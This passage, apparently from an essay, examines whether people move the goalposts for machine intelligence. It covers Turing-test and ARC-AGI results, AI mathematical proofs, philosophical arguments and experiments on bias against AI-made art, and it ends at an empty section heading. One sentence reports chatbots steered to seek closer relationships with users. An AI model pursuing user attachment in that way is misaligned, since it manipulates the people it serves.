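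Kocijan and colleagues are less convincing about what would persuade them now. They suggested larger tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely, but Kocijan and colleagues offered these only as tests that might be necessary. They also wrote that the abilities of systems such as ChatGPT, "even if consistent", do not prove that intelligent machines exist, which makes it hard to tell what would. They rightly warned against assuming that a machine must solve a problem the way a person does, and that warning applies equally to anyone who concludes from an unfamiliar method that the ability must be missing.

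### The Turing test

Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. He expected that within about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questioning. He meant this as a forecast, but people have often used it as a pass mark.

In 2025, Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, released a study that closely followed Turing's format. Nearly 500 people took part. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time and then had to pick the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports the results, which a scientific journal published in 2026.

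| System | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without a character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

A machine must fool at least 30% of interrogators to meet Turing's figure. Both of the newer models did so even without a character to play, but ELIZA and GPT-4o did not. When GPT-4.5 had a character, interrogators judged it to be human more often than they did the actual humans. The conversations lasted five minutes, and a second study extended them to fifteen.

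Bergen said that seeing how the machines passed "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. The models won by making mistakes like a person's rather than by showing how much they knew, and he doubted that this was the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. He had seen how the models passed, and nothing he said shows that he had once regarded a pass as proof of intelligence, though this does look like a standard that changed after a pass.

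The harshest critics had rejected the test long before. Marcus dismissed the new result as he had dismissed similar announcements in 2014, and added that fooling many people is different from fooling a trained judge. A machine could at least meet that objection by passing the harder version. Levesque and colleagues had rejected the test in 2012, because a machine can pass only by pretending to be someone it isn't, and because a program can get through a five-minute chat with jokes and small talk. In Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Peter Millican traced the problem to ELIZA, which had shown that deceiving people was much easier than anyone had supposed.

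The public may well have stopped treating the Turing test as a serious standard just as machines began to pass it. But most of the people who explained why passing didn't matter would never have thought it did. Alan Turing, the only person who certainly held the original standard, died in 1954. He had predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, which is roughly the opposite of the AI effect.

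### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI puzzles are the only case here in which the same author, François Chollet, twice set a new test after machines caught up with the previous one. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, language models took four years to go from 0% on the first version to 5%, the score of GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored about 80% that December. *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), by Chollet and colleagues, reported that o3 scored 3% on the second version. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

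The third version replaced the puzzles with small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. According to the foundation, when it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new AI models, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, reports 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Each version has lasted much less time than the one before.

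One remaining worry is that a designer can answer every pass with another test. Chollet addressed this in December 2024, after o3's result, writing that general intelligence would have arrived when people could no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for machines. By that standard, it would count against him if people could not devise a new test, but not if a machine passed any particular one.

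This is a real commitment, but it is hard to tell when its condition has been met, because failing to devise a task for a while doesn't prove that devising one is impossible. A designer could always ask for more time. The speed of the last round still makes the commitment more meaningful than it was in 2024, because it would be hard to explain away a fourth version that machines solved on the day of its release.

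### Mathematics

In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Olympiad problems have known solutions, and a skeptic could reasonably say the models had practiced on thousands like them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had been open since the mathematician Paul Erdős made it in 1946, so the model had no existing solution to copy. The conjecture was about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

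In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the mathematician Steven Strogatz that machines didn't seem able to "transfer their brilliance to any other domain" than the one they had trained on. She was talking about a program that had mastered an Atari game but had to learn it again if someone moved the paddle a few pixels. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Strogatz read the remark back to her and asked whether it was still true after the Erdős result, in which the model had joined two parts of mathematics in a way that hadn't really been tried.

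Mitchell pointed out that the Atari program wasn't a language model. Language models have trained on so much that "in some sense, they don't have to transfer anything", and she didn't know how to talk about transfer for them, especially in mathematics. This reasoning could be used to dismiss any success as evidence of transfer, since a system that has read everything would never need to transfer what it knows. But Mitchell didn't use it to deny the model credit. She called its combination of two unexpected ideas creative. She also wanted to know how much reasoning the model had generated, how many wrong paths it had taken and how it had recognized the right one. She compared it with a discovery program by Douglas Lenat in the 1970s, which produced hundreds of ideas, mostly junk, and left a person to pick out the good ones. If the model had worked like that, it would be fair to give it less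 credit, and someone with access to its records could check.

Even Strogatz, who said he expects people to fall behind the cutting edge of science very soon, quickly thought of a reason to discount a machine's discovery. He said that mathematicians would consider such a connection "an aesthetic high point" if a person had found it. Almost at once he wondered whether it was easy after all, since a machine that knows everything can try many connections and will occasionally get lucky, though the same would be true of a very well-read mathematician.

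Mitchell also asked whether success in mathematics would lead to progress in other fields, and recalled that Deep Blue's victory had not led to much outside chess. Her comparison can be tested, since progress in other fields would count against it. But it is weaker than it looks, because the reason people gave for discounting Deep Blue was its narrowness. It couldn't discuss the game it had just won. A language model can explain its proof, answer objections and, if asked, talk about poetry, as Hofstadter's imaginary chess program of 1979 could.

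She was speaking before the autumn of 2026, when the results became much stronger. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems efficient algorithms cannot find even slightly better approximate answers. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s and an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Moshkovitz's judgment makes it harder to say that the machines only combine what they have read. A skeptic who still thinks so should be able to describe a proof that would not count as recombination, preferably one that a human mathematician has already produced.

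### How often one person moved a standard

| Milestone | Standard beforehand | Result | What happened to the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Hofstadter, 1979: beating everyone takes general intelligence | Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997 | Hofstadter changed it and said so |
| Go | Johnson and Fotland, 1997: good play takes humanlike intuition | AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in 2016 | Different people spoke before and after |
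| Winograd schemas | Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012: a high score takes thinking | 90.1% in 2019 | Davis and Morgenstern changed it and said so |
| Turing test | Turing, 1950: passing for a person can stand in for thinking | GPT-4.5 passed for the human 73% of the time | Different people spoke before and after |
| ARC-AGI | Chollet, 2019: the puzzles measure skill at learning | Above 95% on the second version, up to 79% on the third version's standard setup | Chollet openly announced each successor |
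| Mathematics | Mitchell, 2021: machines' brilliance doesn't transfer | Disproof of Erdős's conjecture and later proofs, 2026 | Mitchell questioned whether the idea still applies |

In two of the six cases, the same person or team moved a standard. In two others, different people spoke before and after the milestone, and in one, an author openly announced successor tests. Mathematics doesn't fit any of these groups yet, because Mitchell described in 2021 what machines could do but didn't say what would change her mind. The count probably understates how often people move standards. Hofstadter and Davis are easy to identify because they wrote down what they believed and later admitted they had been wrong, but the count would miss a skeptic who did neither.

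## The case that the old tests were wrong

People who stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine has mastered it often have a serious argument for doing so:

1. People chose the task as a test because humans need intelligence to do it well.
2. A machine has now done it well, but in a different way.
3. The machine's way doesn't take intelligence.
4. So doing the task well is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, and people learned this from the machine's success.

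If the premises are true, dropping the test is as reasonable as throwing away a thermometer that turns out to respond to air pressure.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) answered McCorduck's complaint about critics who kept saying "that's not thinking" by arguing, roughly, that playing chess well shows general ability in a person but not necessarily in a program built only to play chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using a general ability that would have served for many other skills. In the 1970s the computer scientist Allen Newell listed what chess involves in people, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and researchers wrongly assumed that a winning program would need these general abilities too. By Chollet's account, Deep Blue's victory taught researchers how to build a chess program but hardly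 anything about human thought.

Even among humans, good chess play is not always a sign of intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a man called Jones who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once. Jones repeats each grandmaster's moves against the other, so they are really playing each other. Anyone who learns this stops admiring Jones, although his moves are as good as before. People care how a player finds the moves, but they usually assume the player worked them out.

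The argument is weakest at the step from "different" to "unintelligent". Block imagined meeting Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and make films that humans enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles. Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians weren't intelligent. A critic therefore needs to explain which ways of doing a task take no intelligence, preferably before the machine succeeds.

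### Standards that critics set in advance

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, was responding to programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man whose hamburger arrives burnt and who storms out without paying, such a program would answer that he hadn't eaten it. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules, in English, for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and a computer following the same rules has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

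The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This doesn't refute the reply, because something can be true of a process inside a person without being true of the person.

Searle thought that a program would not understand Chinese even if it copied every firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons, because understanding depends on the physical powers of the brain and not on the pattern of its activity. His objection was therefore not only that computers and people work on different principles. He allowed that Martians, or an artificial brain with the right powers, might understand. Since he set this standard in 1980, he can't have invented it to discount today's language models.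 But no answer from a computer could meet it. It also gives no reason to expect a computer to fail at any task, since the room in his example never gives a bad answer.

Block argued against the idea that anything able to respond sensibly to whatever people say to it is intelligent. He described a machine that could do this without any intelligence. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always makes sense. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the questioner replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block thought this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because one of the programmers would have thought of any clever pun it made.

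Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block's rough figures were 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He didn't need a real machine, because a single imaginable exception is enough to refute a definition. But since no real machine can work by looking up whole conversations, one that talks sensibly for an hour on any subject must be doing something else, and Block's example gives no reason to discount its performance as evidence. Short tests are less reliable evidence, and Block suggested that a modest store of conversations plus some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things.

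Some defenders of the definition might require that an intelligent system avoid this explosion in the number of possibilities. Block replied that they would then be setting a condition on what goes on inside the machine, which was what he wanted them to admit. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to him, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent. Block had already considered one such failing, that a machine with last year's recordings couldn't discuss this week's news, and pointed out that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

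Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, focused more on what machines would fail to do. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that skilled people act on a feel for the situation that comes from having a body and long experience, and that nobody can fully write this feel down as rules. If he was right, programs that follow written rules should do badly at common sense, and for decades they did. But neural networks learn from examples instead of following written rules, so this part of his argument doesn't apply to them. A critic who cites Dreyfus against language models has to rely on his claim that the feel depends on having a body.

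Chollet's standard is the most useful of the four, because it is about process and a machine can still meet it. He defines intelligence as efficiency in learning. A system counts as more intelligent if it learns to handle harder new situations, or if it needs less built-in knowledge and practice to do so, judged over a range of tasks. Suppose two programs become equally good at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 games and the other after 10 million. They would get the same score on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, provided that its designers didn't build in more knowledge of the game.

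He argued that designers can "buy" skill with enough knowledge or data. His example was a table that lists situations with the right action for each and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. With unlimited examples, the table could master any video game, but it would fail in situations unlike those it stored. He thought something similar had happened with OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after practicing for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

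Chollet concluded in 2019 that the neural networks of the time worked much like that table. He said their successors might do better, but would have to prove it on problems their designers hadn't prepared them for. Newer models have since scored above 95% on the second version of his puzzles. A skeptic can still ask how many similar puzzles the models practiced on, which is the right question by Chollet's definition and one that developers could answer.

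### Checking for leaks and shortcuts

Critics can often check whether a machine solved a task in a way that took little intelligence, so they don't have to rely on philosophy. One common worry about language models is contamination, when test questions leak into the training text. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, an essay skeptical of headlines like its own title, describes subtler problems. Some models may answer a question by retrieving something close to it, and others rely on accidental clues in the questions.

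In one of its examples, a system had learned to identify skin cancer in photographs partly by checking for a ruler. Photographs of cancers were more likely to include one, presumably because doctors measure the growths that worry them. If so, the system was partly repeating a doctor's opinion, much as Jones repeated a grandmaster's moves.

Tests of Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, show how researchers can look for this kind of problem. Its developers trained it on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments, and it did better than purpose-built models on experiments it hadn't seen. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading, Centaur often still fit the choices of people who had read the real instructions. It apparently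 wasn't using what the instructions meant. If its predictions had become much less accurate, that would have been evidence in its favor.

Testers can also write new questions after a model's training has ended. If the model scores 90% on published questions and 60% on new ones of the same difficulty, a critic who asked for new questions can fairly disregard the 90% but has to accept the 60%. Examiners likewise write new papers every year because they know that students memorize old ones.

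In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that people infer a system's "capabilities" from its scores on a limited set of questions, and that these claims are unsupported without a theory of how the system gets the answers right. New questions alone wouldn't meet this standard, but neither would a driving test, which is short and given by examiners who have no theory of how the candidate's brain steers a car. But examiners have long experience of how people drive after passing. Nobody has that experience with a new model, which may fail where a person with the same score wouldn't, so it makes sense to test models more widely than people.

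Bender also argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named one coherent set of technologies. She says it has been a marketing term since the organizers of a 1956 summer project used it to tie together research on programming languages, neural networks and other topics. It now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, match photographs of faces, play Go and produce text. If these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, Deep Blue's victory wasn't evidence about "AI", and decades of successes don't show one machine becoming more intelligent.

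That is a good reply to anyone who treats Deep Blue, AlphaGo and a chatbot as stages in the development of a single system. It is weaker against a language model that can translate, write software and prove theorems, because one system does all three. The reply also limits what skeptics can argue, since someone who thinks AI isn't one thing can't use ELIZA's lack of understanding as evidence against a modern chatbot. And because Bender considers intelligence ill-defined in humans too, she has no more basis for calling a machine unintelligent than others have for calling it intelligent.

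### Whether the denial always comes afterwards

Krašovec (2025), a sociologist of technology at the University of Ljubljana, rejects this whole line of defense in *The AI effect today*. Krašovec argues that the denial of a machine's intelligence "always comes ex post", and that nobody says a task takes no real intelligence until a machine can do it.

Krašovec explains this by how people experience their own minds. They can observe their own awareness but not the processes that make them intelligent, so they assume that intelligence and awareness go together. When chatbots were simple, people could enjoy pretending that they were aware, as they do with puppets. That pretence is no longer enjoyable when the machine is really intelligent. If people admitted that it was intelligent, they would feel forced to call it aware. They are sure it isn't aware, so they deny that it is intelligent.

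The main evidence is a set of comments on AlphaGo. Before 2016, people said Go required something like artistic intuition. Afterwards, the writer James Bridle grouped it with chess as a narrow puzzle, and the critics Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri stressed that its rules are fixed. Meredith Broussard, who has written a book on the limits of computers, denied that AlphaGo was intelligent on the grounds that "It has no consciousness."

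Broussard's remark fits the explanation very well. The rest of the case is weaker, because Krašovec doesn't show that Bridle, Gray or Suri ever thought Go required intuition. The word "always" is also wrong. Searle, Block and Dreyfus published their standards decades before AlphaGo. Chollet's standard came later, but it doesn't include awareness, and it predates the language models that people now judge by it. Even Krašovec uses a process criterion. Krašovec defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous and effective decisions by sensing the environment, and says older programs lacked it because they applied preset rules. By that standard Deep Blue wasn't intelligent, however well it played. Krašovec and the critics agree that process matters but disagree about which processes count.

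People can also be honest when they state a standard only after the fact. gus1365199 describes a seminar on whether chatbots can be friends. Some of the students had friendships with people entirely in text, so a chatbot seemed able to offer the same thing. One student then realized that these friends had always assumed they would meet if one of them traveled near the other. Nobody had mentioned this before chatbots came along, but the student hadn't invented it to exclude them, since the student would have been hurt if a human friend had come to town and not got in touch.

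### Whether people would meet the same standard

A process criterion is unfair if people would fail it too. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) applied the term "anthropofabulation" to AI. Buckner had used it since 2013 for the habit of comparing other minds with an exaggerated picture of the human mind. He noticed the habit in words such as "real" and "genuine", which critics can redefine whenever a machine meets the old standard. Some had claimed that neural networks don't do "real" learning because they can't justify what they have learned with formal definitions, as a mathematics student can. Buckner pointed out that, by that standard, children don't really learn to walk or talk.

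Buckner's best-developed example is the complaint that neural networks need far too much data, when people seem to learn what a new toy looks like from one encounter. Human vision takes in at least ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who plays with a toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and Buckner thought it would be fairer to count the encounter as tens of thousands of examples than as one.

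This correction works better for toys than for Go, because looking at the same position a thousand times doesn't teach a player a thousand things about Go. AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, at least 2,000 times as many as Lee Sedol played in his lifetime, which Buckner put at no more than 50,000. The many continuations Lee played out in his head should also count as experience, but they are unlikely to close the whole gap. By Chollet's definition, Lee was therefore probably the more intelligent learner, even though he lost.

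Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrowed a distinction from linguistics and child psychology between what a system knows (competence) and what it manages to show (performance). Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they evidently expect things to fall. Firestone wanted researchers to make similar allowances for machines. Some image-recognition networks confidently labeled a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle, which looked absurd. But the networks had to choose from a restricted list of labels and couldn't answer that the pattern only looked a bit like a crossword puzzle. When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same list, they tended to choose the same labels as the networks.

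Sometimes people and machines still differ when the test is fair. Researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial, and all nine did little better than chance. Firestone found no unfair disadvantage that would explain the result, and he accepted that the difference was probably deep. It may not have been permanent, since later systems do well on Chollet's puzzles, many of which depend on noticing that two shapes are the same.

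Allowances of this kind mostly excuse failures, whereas the AI effect discounts successes. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have named a bias of each kind. One is overlooking an outside obstacle that made a capable model fail. The other, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's successful strategy just because people use a different one. Block meant his Martian example to prevent this second mistake, in which "different" is taken to mean "unintelligent".

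### When "it is only statistics" proves too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. After AlphaGo won, the AI critic Kate Crawford wrote that its surprising moves were not magic but "statistical analysis at scale". Krašovec replied that one could just as well say that Lee's brain was firing billions of neurons, so his play was only chemistry, not real intelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander has suggested more generally that any intelligence would break down into unintelligent parts once people understood it. McDermott defended Deep Blue in much the same way in 1997.

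If Alexander is right, finding unintelligent parts inside a machine is no evidence either way, because they would turn up whether or not the machine was intelligent (a likelihood ratio of 1). But this objection doesn't answer every argument against a machine's intelligence. Jones and the table of conversations are unimpressive because somebody else did the thinking, which isn't true of everything with simple parts. Block considered whether his reasoning would deny intelligence to any machine that people had designed. He answered that if designers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents.

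Searle can also escape the objection. He agreed that the brain is a machine made of parts, but he held that those parts have a physical power, which programs lack, to produce understanding. However, he presented this as an empirical assumption and didn't say what the power was, so nobody can yet check a computer for it.

People who say "it is only statistics" can often repair the argument by adding what the statistics can't do. For example, they might claim that a model only continues text the way similar texts continue, so it will fail where no similar text exists. Not every brain has this limit, and the claim would be false if the model solved a problem unlike any in its training.

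### When to discount a machine's proof

Suppose a language model produces a proof of a mathematical conjecture, and a proof-checking program confirms every step. The proof is correct, so the only open question is how much it shows about the model. That depends on how the model found the proof, and any method that counts against the model should count equally against a mathematician who used it.

| Finding about the model | Should people give it less credit? | The same finding about a mathematician |
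|---|---|---|
| The proof was in its training text | Yes, nearly all the credit goes | Copying earns no credit either |
| A person supplied the main idea | Yes, for that idea | Coauthors share credit in the same way |
| It offers the same proof when someone alters the conjecture to make it false | Yes, it has probably not understood the proof | A student who did this would seem to have memorized it |
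| It failed thousands of times, and the proof checker picked out the success | Somewhat | Mathematicians also fail often, but usually judge their own attempts |
| It trained on more mathematics than anyone could read | Yes as a learner, no as a prover | Forty years of study don't make a theorem less impressive |
| It works by predicting the next word | No | Firing neurons don't count against anyone |

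The failed attempts are the hardest to judge, because people draw opposite conclusions from them. When Mitchell discussed the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, she asked how many wrong paths the model had taken, since a program that produces mostly junk deserves less credit. Richardson and colleagues regard abandoned attempts as the substance of intelligence and a finished proof as only a trace of it, so by their standard a model that found the proof immediately would be more suspect.

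Both views make sense if we judge a model by how it chooses its attempts. There are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 characters drawn from an alphabet of 50. Blind search would never find a proof among them, for the same reason that nobody could build Block's machine. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is therefore choosing them extremely well, even if it needs a checker to identify the one that worked. It deserves less credit than a mathematician who can recognize the right idea without help, but far more than a machine that types at random.

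The most damaging findings in the table are unlikely to apply to the strongest results of 2026, because there was no existing disproof of Erdős's conjecture to copy and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture relied on a new construction. A skeptic could still point out that the models had read an enormous amount, which is relevant to how efficiently they learn.

Richardson and colleagues also argue for withholding credit because no current system decides for itself which problems are worth solving. That is a limitation, but a mathematician who settles one of Erdős's conjectures didn't choose the question either. The researchers propose tests that would apply equally to people and machines. In one, the tester gives the solver a problem that has no single answer and checks whether the solver notices. In another, the tester disputes a solution halfway through to see whether the solver defends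 it, corrects it or gives in. In a third, the solver returns to a related problem weeks later, without notes, so the tester can see whether the earlier work changed how the solver thinks.

Most deployed language models would struggle with that last test because their internal settings stay fixed between releases. The test measures something important about learning, but failing it is no reason to discount a model's proof. A mathematician with amnesia who proved a theorem in one afternoon would also fail, and nobody would conclude that proving it took no intelligence.

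## Experiments on whether people change their standards

Historical cases depend on the few people who wrote their standards down. An experiment can test hundreds of people by telling some of them about a machine's success and comparing their answers with the others'. Since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, psychologists have run dozens of experiments on how people react to AI's achievements. Most of these measure opinions about what makes people human or how good a work of art is, rather than what counts as intelligence.

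### What people consider essential to being human

The psychologist Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published the best-known experiments in 2023, when both were at Stanford University. Their five studies, with 5,111 participants, grew out of conversations about AlphaGo. Santoro recalled that people often seemed defensive and that "the talk would gravitate to what the AI couldn't yet do" (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*).

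Santoro and Monin started with a list of 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten are distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, being moral and feeling love. When they surveyed 200 people to check the list, respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but only slightly more capable on the shared ones.

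In the main experiment, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 others read one about the remarkable qualities of trees. Everyone then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes.

Santoro and Monin also considered demand effects, which occur when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and respond accordingly. One study tested whether demand effects alone could explain the result, and another tested whether people react this way to any nonhuman thing they think of in human terms. The result held up, and in the last study just mentioning AI's advances was enough to produce it.

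Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes humans share with machines, but they did not. People who had just read about machines using logic considered logic as essential to being human as other people did. The two psychologists named their finding the "AI Effect", which is confusing because the older AI effect is closer to the result they predicted but did not find.

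Giving more weight to the distinctive attributes can still lower a machine's score. Suppose someone judges how humanlike a machine is by adding up points for the 20 attributes, each worth 5, and gives it full marks for the ten shared ones and none for the ten distinctive ones. It scores 50 out of 100. If the distinctive attributes become worth 6 points each, the machine scores 50 out of 110, or 45%, even though shared attributes such as logic are still worth 5 points each.

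Readers of the two articles may also have kept the same standard but answered slightly different questions. "Essential to being human" can mean whatever sets people apart from the thing the reader has just read about. Love separates people from computers better than logic does, but both separate people from trees.

Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, had already found a similar pattern. In their preliminary study, a Go champion's defeat by AI threatened people's sense of humans as rational. In later studies, participants prompted to compare humans with machines were more likely to treat emotional responsiveness as uniquely human. Psychologists call this social creativity, in which a group that loses one comparison turns to another that it can win.

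Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became popular. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they asked whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by AI's progress.

### Criteria for judging art

The preprint *Moving the Goal Posts* comes closer to testing the accusation, because it examines the criteria people use to judge work. The researchers compared discussions in Reddit art forums and reviews on the art website Artnet written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those written afterwards. After the release, writers gave more importance to criteria that don't apply to AI, relative to those that do.

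This comparison can't show that any individual changed, since different people may have been posting by then. The date is also an odd choice for art, because ChatGPT began as a text generator and popular image generators had reached the public a few months earlier.

The team's preregistered experiment is more convincing. Some participants evaluated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others saw only human-made sculptures. When rating the human-made sculpture, those who had seen the AI-made one gave more weight to criteria that are less applicable to AI. They applied the new standard to human work, so they at least weren't reserving it for machines. They may have been protecting a belief that art is special to humans, or the contrast may have made them notice something they had always valued.

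In the experiments reported in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, people thought more highly of a painting labeled as human-made when they saw it next to one labeled as AI-made.

### Lower ratings for the same work

Many more experiments keep the work the same and change only what people believe about who made it. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four, with 1,708 participants. People liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI. They also found it less creative and felt less awe, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues interpret this as people defending a shaken worldview. But people who have always believed that only humans can be creative would rate AI art as less creative without having changed their minds.

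The longest series, reported by Raj, Berg and Seamans in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, had 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, mostly using poems and stories that ChatGPT had written. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when readers learned of AI's involvement, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The penalty did not reliably shrink when the researchers gave the AI a name and a gender, presented it as a person's tool, or asked readers to judge coherence instead of artistry. Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that readers' sense that the writing was less authentic best explained the lower ratings.

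In one experiment in the series, some of the 1,526 participants first read about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities, while others read about quantum computing or rated a story before reading any article. If news of progress makes people judge AI more harshly, the penalty should have been larger among those who had read about its abilities. Raj and colleagues found no significant difference. One article may have added little to what people already knew about ChatGPT, but the result suggests that people steadily dislike AI writing rather than raising their standards as AI improves.

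*Human bias in evaluating AI product creativity* provides some evidence on the other side. People rated AI-labeled products as less creative only when the products were highly useful, and those who felt threatened by AI marked them down more. The AI effect predicts this pattern, whereas a general dislike of AI should also lower the ratings of useless products. But those ratings may already have been too low to fall much.

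Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used a 1947 book by Raymond Queneau that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They chose 30 of his versions, had GPT-4 write its own in the same styles, and asked 556 people which of each pair fitted the style better. People picked GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without authorship labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with swapped labels. They also report that labels led evaluators to reverse their criteria, praising a feature under one label and criticizing it under the other. This is stronger evidence of a flexible standard than a lower rating would be, because the evaluators' own reasons changed to suit the label.

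Thirteen language models did the same task, and the labels shifted their choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. Language models presumably have no pride in being human to defend, but they could have picked up the preference from what people write or from the human feedback used in training. Some of the people in these experiments may likewise be repeating a common opinion about AI art rather than defending themselves.

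A lower opinion of AI writing may not affect what people do. The economist Martin Abel gave 654 people a short story labeled as human or AI writing, and they rated it lower when it was labeled as AI. But they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

People can also avoid giving AI credit by assuming that a person did the work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed which of 50 pictures were human-made. People who had chosen a given picture as their favorite were 22.1 percentage points more likely than others to judge it human-made, and the gap was about the same for AI-made pictures as for the rest. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47% of favorites were AI-made. Many of these people thought a person had made their favorite,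 so they never had to reconsider their opinion. The data can't show whether they thought a person had made the picture because it was beautiful, or liked it more because they thought a person had made it.

### Movement toward giving AI credit

Some people's standards seem to be moving in AI's favor. Many philosophers hold that creativity requires conscious intention. Berys Gaut argued in 2010 that someone who knocks over pots of paint and happens to produce a beautiful picture has not been creative. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) want to drop this requirement, partly because they think people no longer follow it when they use the word "creative". They searched Google's collection of digitized books and a large archive of online news, and found that the phrase "creative AI" had become much more common, with a sharp rise in books from about 2017.

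This is weak evidence of a change of mind. As Pearson and colleagues acknowledge, the phrase also appears in sentences that deny AI is creative. It can also mean AI for creative work, as "medical AI" means AI for medicine. Their data end in 2022 and so exclude nearly all of the period in which the public has used chatbots. Gaut's requirement predates today's image generators, so philosophers who apply it to these systems haven't moved the goalposts.

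*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested chatbots adjusted to seek a closer relationship with the user. People's ratings of how conscious AI seems were about 11 percentage points higher after a month of repeated conversations, but a single conversation made no significant difference. Reactions to one article or label may therefore not predict well what people will think after years of using AI.

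Kim and McGill found in *AI-induced dehumanization* that people credit machines that have social and emotional skills with a humanlike mind, and that this makes them see actual people as more like the machines. Santoro and Monin's participants did roughly the opposite by stressing what sets humans apart.

### Judgments of reasoning and intelligence

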